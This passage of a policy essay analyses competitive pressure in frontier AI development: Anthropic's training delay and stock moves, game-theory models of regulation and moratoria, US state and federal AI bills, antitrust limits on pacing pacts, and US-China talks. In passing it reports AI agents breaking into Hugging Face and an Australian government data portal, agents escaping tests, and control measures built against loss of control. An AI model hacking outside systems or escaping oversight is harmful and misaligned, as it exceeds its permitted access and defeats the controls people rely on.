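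Computer simulations give the idea some theoretical support. Cimpeanu and colleagues put the exposure model's AI developers in networks where a few had far more connections than the rest, then made some of the best-connected ones permanently safe. In a long race, one such developer among a thousand was usually enough to make everyone else safe eventually, but a short race required more.

That fits Amodei's view that the race to the top works best for a leading company. But well-connected developers in these networks also earn more in total because they take part in more contests, and others copy them partly for that reason. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the networks behaved much like a population without leaders. In the simulation, then, safety spreads from developers that are visibly prospering, and others would have much less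 reason to copy a careful company that was losing money.

Anthropic's reputation among people who care about safety is also less secure than it was. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe developer. If people who care about safety stop preferring Anthropic, its rivals will have one less reason to copy it.

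Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A prospectus covers everything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that the effect is "very strong," but it is a more cautious version of it.

### What investors made of the delay

When Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had postponed its next large training run, its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening of trading, Nolan reports. By the end of the day they had gained 15.9%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The rise alone does not show that investors like caution.

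There are several other explanations. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds tracking an index have to hold the shares in it, which increases demand and pushes up the price. Other AI stocks were recovering too. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes a second day of gains after a long selloff.

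Anthropic's shares had also started to recover before the essay. They fell to $73.85 on November 25, well below their IPO price of $83, and by December 3 they had reached a record $122.18 after a six-session rally reported in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They rose 10.98% on Friday, November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

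On Monday the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange's stocks, rose 1.4%, and Anthropic's stock rose 14.5 percentage points more. On Friday, when there was no essay, the index rose about 2.3% and Anthropic's stock beat it by nearly 9 points. The stock had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to show how much it moves on an ordinary day.

Investors could have read about the delay in the October prospectus before they bought. The essay mainly added the delay's exact length, the possibility of an extension and the plans for new rules.

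Rumors also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which protects nearly everything on the internet. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and Nolan reports that some experts thought they were exaggerated. If investors believed the rumors, some of Monday's buying may have been a bet on a dangerous capability rather than on restraint.

Tech Trenches mentions the index funds and admits that nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused, but still concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion is too strong, because the shares would have risen by about the same amount if the delay had taken 3% off the price while everything else added 19%.

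Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It also warned that failing to manage AI's risks could damage its brand and business. Investors could lose money either way, and the share price so far doesn't show which risk they fear more.

Slower growth seems to worry investors. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down about 4% after news of its summer revenue. The company also has less room for a long slowdown than its bank balance suggests. It had $131 billion before the listing and raised about $107 billion more from the share sale and a private placement, but it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Many of those costs are fixed, while most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. According to NDTV Profit, the company has warned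 that disappointing growth could leave it short of cash. A six-week delay is unlikely to cause a shortage, but a much longer one that rivals did not match might.

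## From public alarm to rules for every developer

A law could make every developer accept the same delay, so a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that carried on. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued for federal rules for this reason in October. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff thought voluntary safeguards insufficient because the industry has "too much of a collective action problem." The two-company table at the start illustrates this problem.

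### What a common rule changes

In that table, hurrying always earns a company one point more than being careful. Now suppose a regulator fines companies that hurry. If it catches each offender with probability *q* and the fine is *F* points, being careful is the better choice when

*q·F* > 1

If the fine is 2 points, the regulator has to catch more than half of the offenders to make both companies careful. Each company then gets 3 points instead of 1, so both gain from a law that restricts them. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

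If the regulator catches only a fifth of offenders, the expected fine is 0.4 points. Both companies keep hurrying and end up with 0.6 each, which is worse than having no law. If the law covers only company A, and A obeys it, A gets 0 and B gets 4, so the unregulated developer takes the lead. A rule can also cost so much to follow that only the largest companies survive. That would reduce competitive pressure only by removing rivals, including careful ones.

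Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competition. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died. Aviation already had a powerful regulator, so the case is also a warning about weak enforcement.

### When enforcement helps and when it only slows useful work

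Han and colleagues, whose model of customers punishing carelessness came up earlier, built it to find out when regulation helps. Four of its seven variables are already familiar: the market *b*, the cost of precautions *c*, the unsafe speed *s* and the chance of exposure *p*. The other three are:

- *W* is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach the final goal.
- *B* is the prize for getting there first.
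- *x* is the chance that a developer that is always unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything.

In a short race, the prize per round, *B*/*W*, is far larger than *b*. Two safe developers share the prize and earn *B*/(2*W*) each per round. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times as fast but keep the prize only if they avoid a setback, so each can expect (1 − *x*)·*s·B*/(2*W*). The pair does better by being safe when

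*x* > 1 − 1/*s*

At a speed of 1.5, that means a setback risk above 33%. Safe conduct still spreads only above 78%, so there are three regions:

| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads without a rule | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Leaves them all better off |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

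In a long race, income from customers matters more than the prize, and enforcement can be too strict. With the earlier numbers (a market worth 4 and a safety cost of 1), a 10% chance of a setback and a 50% chance of exposure, safe conduct spreads even though developers earn 1 each per round if all are safe and 1.35 if all are unsafe. If nobody exposed unsafe conduct, developers would take more risks and earn 1.8 each. In this case, Han and colleagues would relax the monitoring.

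However, welfare here means the developers' average earnings, which leaves out the public. If each setback in the short race also harms outsiders by ten times a developer's share of the prize, the point above which safety is better for everyone falls from 33% to 3%, and the region where enforcement does harm nearly disappears.

The model is more useful for choosing a kind of rule. Exposure hardly matters in a short race, so a regulator has to threaten unsafe developers' chance of collecting the prize. With a 60% chance of a setback, for example, safe conduct spreads only if the regulator also keeps more than 44% of unsafe developers from collecting it. Han and colleagues conclude that controlling speed is essential in a short race and monitoring is crucial in a long one. So if AI that builds its own successors is close, disclosure alone will do little, and the law has to let regulators delay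 or block an AI model.

### A promise at the White House

President Trump at first dismissed the September calls for a slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on September 14 he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax." On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

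Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

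The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, and describes it as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing development. The outside auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

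The accord's reach is also limited. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either.

The accord still gave later rules a starting point. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. By early December, the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This sets a date for the third layer, but it concerns testing and does not affect the pace of development.

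### Three states go first

California, New York and Illinois already had laws on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had set out "trust but verify" principles for California, and all three laws broadly fit that approach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028.

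None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. They may reduce competitive pressure slightly, because every large developer has to pay for reporting and none can save money by not doing it. But New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company like Anthropic, which took in about that much every eight minutes last summer.

A company can also comply formally without changing how it handles safety. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game.

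Europe has had trouble with a similar duty. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not notify the European Union's AI Office of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. LawAI thinks unclear wording may be partly responsible, since developers can't easily tell which incidents the law covers. When a reporting law misses some incidents, rivals and the public have fewer risk reports to respond to.

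### The midterms and three federal bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

That question combined two issues, and candidates had blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, so some of those voters may have had no opinion about rogue agents. The AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

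Any law will probably need Republican support. Democrats would be four votes short of ending Senate debate on most bills. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats would be about 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

The three main proposals under consideration would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

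The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on June 4 and introduced the bill on July 23. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before the introduction, too late to have inspired the bill. The original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk." Trahan's revision has no binding federal safety standards, but Lau and colleagues report that it was to include disclosure and audits of AI's role in building new models.

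Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could slow releases without slowing research. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so a check at release would not have prevented the attack.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The bill would let the government limit how quickly a company's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into its models. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

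| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Disclosure and testing | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls and outside evaluators | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published frameworks, faster reports | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Yearly outside audits from 2028 | Not covered |
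| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent evaluation | Only by blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent evaluation | Approval can delay a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on growth in capabilities |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halts would come almost immediately. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the tasks would become about 14 times as long before the Act's main limits applied.

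The clearest sign that alarm affected Congress is that it backed away from overriding state AI laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. The election may explain part of this change, since Democrats no longer needed to offer as much to Republicans. Alarm is more directly linked to the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan proposal for standards on controlling agents, because its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack, according to WLRN.

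### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his own outline for a law on November 30. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an account in Spanish, gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
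3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model can't help to develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Companies can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety has improved to match. A qualified agency sets the levels.

The first three principles mainly concern disclosure and testing, although the power to block a training run could also affect the pace of development. The last two directly concern pace. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a "control rod," the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control.

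By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the wait would set a developer back 10 to 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it made research twice as fast. This is more than four times the effect of the 14-day rule, and rivals would have to wait too.

The fifth principle could slow development much more, but Amodei proposes no levels. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found it far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would do so. Without levels, nobody can tell whether such a rule would stop a model that companies now plan to build.

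Some critics think this approach is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for the ban that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed on AI too powerful for humans to control. In terms of Han and colleagues' model, a ban removes the prize, so it would ease a short race more than any waiting period. It would also need the best enforcement, because a developer that broke it would have no lawful competitor.

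### Why the companies can't simply agree

A private agreement to slow down would be quicker than a law, but it might be illegal. On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed, mainly on September 12, to slow AI development, and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July employees' letter as an early step.

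The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, to companies lobbying for regulation, or even to companies asking for an antitrust exemption. An agreement may be hard to prove, because Musk and Demis Hassabis committed their companies to nothing specific. The companies' best defense may be that they did not slow down together, since the releases continued.

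A substantive agreement between AI developers to slow down carries real legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US law against such deals. Existing protections for joint research cover it only partly.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

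*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Officials have taken a similar view. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited AI companies to raise their concerns and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows competitors to share information about cyberattacks.

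But Altman and Amodei may have had different things in mind. If two companies warn each other about a way for agents to escape a test, they are sharing technical information, much as the 2014 statement allows. An agreement to train no larger model before June would limit what they produce, which Mondaq notes the statement doesn't necessarily cover. A bill by Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks would protect the sharing of information about loss of control and other threats. It would speed up the exchange of risk reports between rivals without letting them agree on how fast to develop AI.

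A law avoids the antitrust problem because each company obeys the government rather than making a deal with competitors. Antitrust law therefore makes legislation more important to anyone who wants the companies to slow down together. Congress could also exempt such deals from antitrust law, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give the companies an exemption.

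### Who gains from the rules

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thinks alarm about AI may serve the companies that spread it. He accuses companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption of "asking for barriers to entry" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Aidan Gomez, a cofounder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest effort by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded the video startup Argil, argued that rules only rich companies can afford would let them "close the club behind them," according to Freedom Bunker.

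Gomez and Le Pogam run smaller AI companies, so they have their own interests, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and regulators shared the worry.

One reply is that the rules would not cover small companies. In June, Anthropic proposed covering only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The June congressional draft also used a $500 million revenue threshold. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the draft would cover.

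The burden would still be uneven. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.015% at its summer rate of sales. A 2% cost is unlikely to keep out a company that can afford to train a frontier model. But if smaller companies are exempt, a careless one could build a dangerous model without coming under the law. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for such a model to fall, and proposed reviewing the thresholds every year.

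The waiting period is also an odd way to protect a leader, because it would mostly delay the company with the most capable new model while competitors used the time to catch up. The objection is stronger against capability limits. If Anthropic had already met a safety standard and a newcomer had not, the newcomer would have to stop while Anthropic continued. That could benefit both safety and Anthropic's profits.

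Anthropic's private lobbying shows a different kind of self-interest. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft bill that leaked in October. It would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws and let outside evaluators certify themselves. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill looks more like an attempt to get weak rules for everyone, including Anthropic, than a plan to keep out newcomers, because small companies can easily afford cheap audits.

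After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the language on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only its own protection would want a federal law that states could not exceed and that shielded it from lawsuits. Public criticism of the draft may have changed Anthropic's position, or at least what it was willing to say in public.

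Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could block a model. The October draft did include a check on them. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead. This kind of check makes it harder for officials to abuse their power, but also harder for them to stop a dangerous model in time.

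## How the United States and China read the same warnings

American laws don't bind developers in China, so a rule that covered every American company equally would still leave them competing with DeepSeek and Z.ai. Governments can do more about foreign rivals than companies can, because they control chip exports, subsidies and some of the largest contracts.

Suppose a government learns that a new AI model can break into power grids. It may decide that nobody should build a stronger model until defenders have caught up. Or it may expect its rival to have the same ability soon, and decide that its own developers should get it first. A government that takes the report seriously could make either decision, depending on what it expects its rival to do and which danger it has in mind. The type of danger matters because a lead in AI gives some protection against another country's hackers but doesn't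 help with a system that its own makers can't control.

### Trump and the American lead

Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within a day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). After the visit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes." On November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

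His position on slowing down hardly changed in those ten weeks. During that time he signed a voluntary accord with six executives, but it didn't require anyone to slow down.

People draw different conclusions from the United States' lead over China in AI. Trump told reporters that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and gave it as a reason not to share anything with China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei thinks the lead gives the United States time to work on safety. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to allow talks. A report that China was catching up could therefore make both pacing AI development and diplomacy harder.

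Trump's estimate may also be too generous, given how close Z.ai had come by August to the best American models at writing cyberattacks.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Amodei wanted China to join a slowdown eventually. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from stealing American models or training on their outputs without permission, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Chinese officials responded mostly to these proposed restrictions.

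Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The day before, an editorial in the state-run Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook." The newsletter writer Alberto misattributes that phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Xi's own remarks were milder. At the White House on September 24, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control."

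Other Chinese officials also acknowledged a danger. The Los Angeles Times notes that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster build-up of systems to prevent AI security risks. So Beijing rejected Amodei's plan without dismissing the risk, while Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection by asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power. Amodei could reply that a country free to catch up has less reason to make a deal. But a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the safety argument is meant to protect the American lead, especially since Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers.

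Chinese academics have been more hopeful. A center for AI governance at Fudan University (2026) wrote in May that long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising." There is less evidence about developers. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers feared an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). One anonymous source can't speak for an industry, but the worry was about losing users, and a company worried about that has little reason to see American restrictions as safety measures.

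### The incident hotline

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. That was two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports further discussions just before Xi's visit to Washington on September 23–25.

The hotline came out of that visit. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and another round of the dialogue in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, is nearly identical except that it replaces "AI" with "SI," for "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. China's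 foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, suggests the hotline could be used if American AI agents accidentally got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. He says nobody knows how the United States would convince China that this wasn't an attack. Such an accident is now plausible, since OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government data portal. The break-ins may well explain why the leaders added the hotline to a dialogue they had already planned, though neither government gave that reason.

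Neither published text defines an incident or names who would answer a hotline call. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. A well-designed hotline would make an accident less likely to start a conflict, but it would do little to reduce the competitive pressure on both countries to develop AI quickly.

The November meeting in Shenzhen added a little. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about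 nuclear weapons in 2024. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for human control.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A shared testing requirement would affect companies directly, unlike the hotline. Chan considers anything like an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

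### From governments to companies

A government that wants its country to win can reward the leading developer. In the two-company table at the start, a company gets 4 points if it alone hurries and 3 if both are careful. If the government promises a contract or subsidy worth 2 points to the company with the most capable model, hurrying alone is worth 6. To keep both companies careful, a regulator would then need an expected fine of more than 3 points instead of more than 1.

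Procurement can push companies toward safety as well as away from it, depending on the conditions. If only careful companies can win the contract, and two careful companies split it, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, as long as the contract is worth more than 2 points.

Even when no money is involved, fear of a foreign rival gives companies a respectable reason to keep building AI. Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." This repeats Anthropic's founding argument, with China as the rival instead of a careless competitor.

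Export controls are the main alternative to speed, since a country can keep its lead by slowing its rival. Anthropic has argued for them in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed. China would catch up in 24 months at full speed, or in 48 months if chip controls cut its speed by a quarter. If the lead were six months, China would catch up in 12 or 24 months.

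The newest U.S. controls date from November 16, when the Commerce Department restricted overseas data centers that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies and required export licenses for such chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The rule probably won't cut off all of this access, and losing a quarter of its computing power would not necessarily slow a developer by a quarter.

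The rule followed reports that smugglers had moved Nvidia chips into China, so it is poor evidence that reports of AI risk lead to export controls. It does show that the two policies conflict. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still promised more cooperation on AI.

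The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American controls on China partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. The controls increase Chinese distrust, and they benefit the United States less than it thinks if that belief is wrong. If the belief is right, China has a strong reason to get around them.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two selfish states would ever agree to stop racing toward superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A pausing state takes full precautions and never causes a disaster. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, a figure they base on surveys of experts.

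Winning safely is worth 1. Four other quantities matter:

- *C* is what a loss of control costs each state.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − *W*.
- *Δ* is the leader's head start.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a head start counts.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*))

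Racing while the other state pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's capability.

If two states are evenly matched, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time. If *C* is 3, its victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 on average, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × 0.40, or 0.33. The table gives all the values for two levels of *C*.

| What a state gets if | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
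|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. If a risk report convinces both governments that losing control would be three times as bad (*C* = 3), each would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. By these numbers, a government should then pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. If *C* rose to 6, a 13% chance would be enough.

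More generally, let *p* be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) · (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) · *p* − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85·*W*/0.15) · (exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1) · *p* − 1

These formulas give the following results for different head starts:

| Leader's head start | Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both can pause if *C* is at least | Pausing is the only equilibrium if *C* is above |
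|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

A larger lead makes a moratorium harder to reach but less dependent on trust. With a head start of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds 1.35, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.56, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Export controls that widen the American lead would therefore make it easier for the United States to pause alone and harder to persuade China to join.

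Restraint also depends on how much worse losing is than winning. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing (*W* = 0.7), the *C* at which two equal states could both pause would fall from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling *σ* has a similar effect, lowering the threshold to 0.76. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that *W* is 1, and restraint is harder if both governments believe it.

In the equations, one state still wins safely when both pause, so each can expect 0.50. A real ban might leave both with nothing. A state would then gain by racing alone until *C* reached 5.67, so a lasting moratorium would need much more fear than the table indicates.

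Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know the true value of *C*, although they accept that governments act on perceptions. They argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, polls, government AI safety institutes and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend among governments is less steady than they suggest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, though readers can check the paper's algebra for themselves.

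### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. The physicist Leo Szilard had drafted most of it. The letter is probably the most famous warning that started an arms race, but the United States at first responded only by forming a committee and providing $6,000 for experiments.

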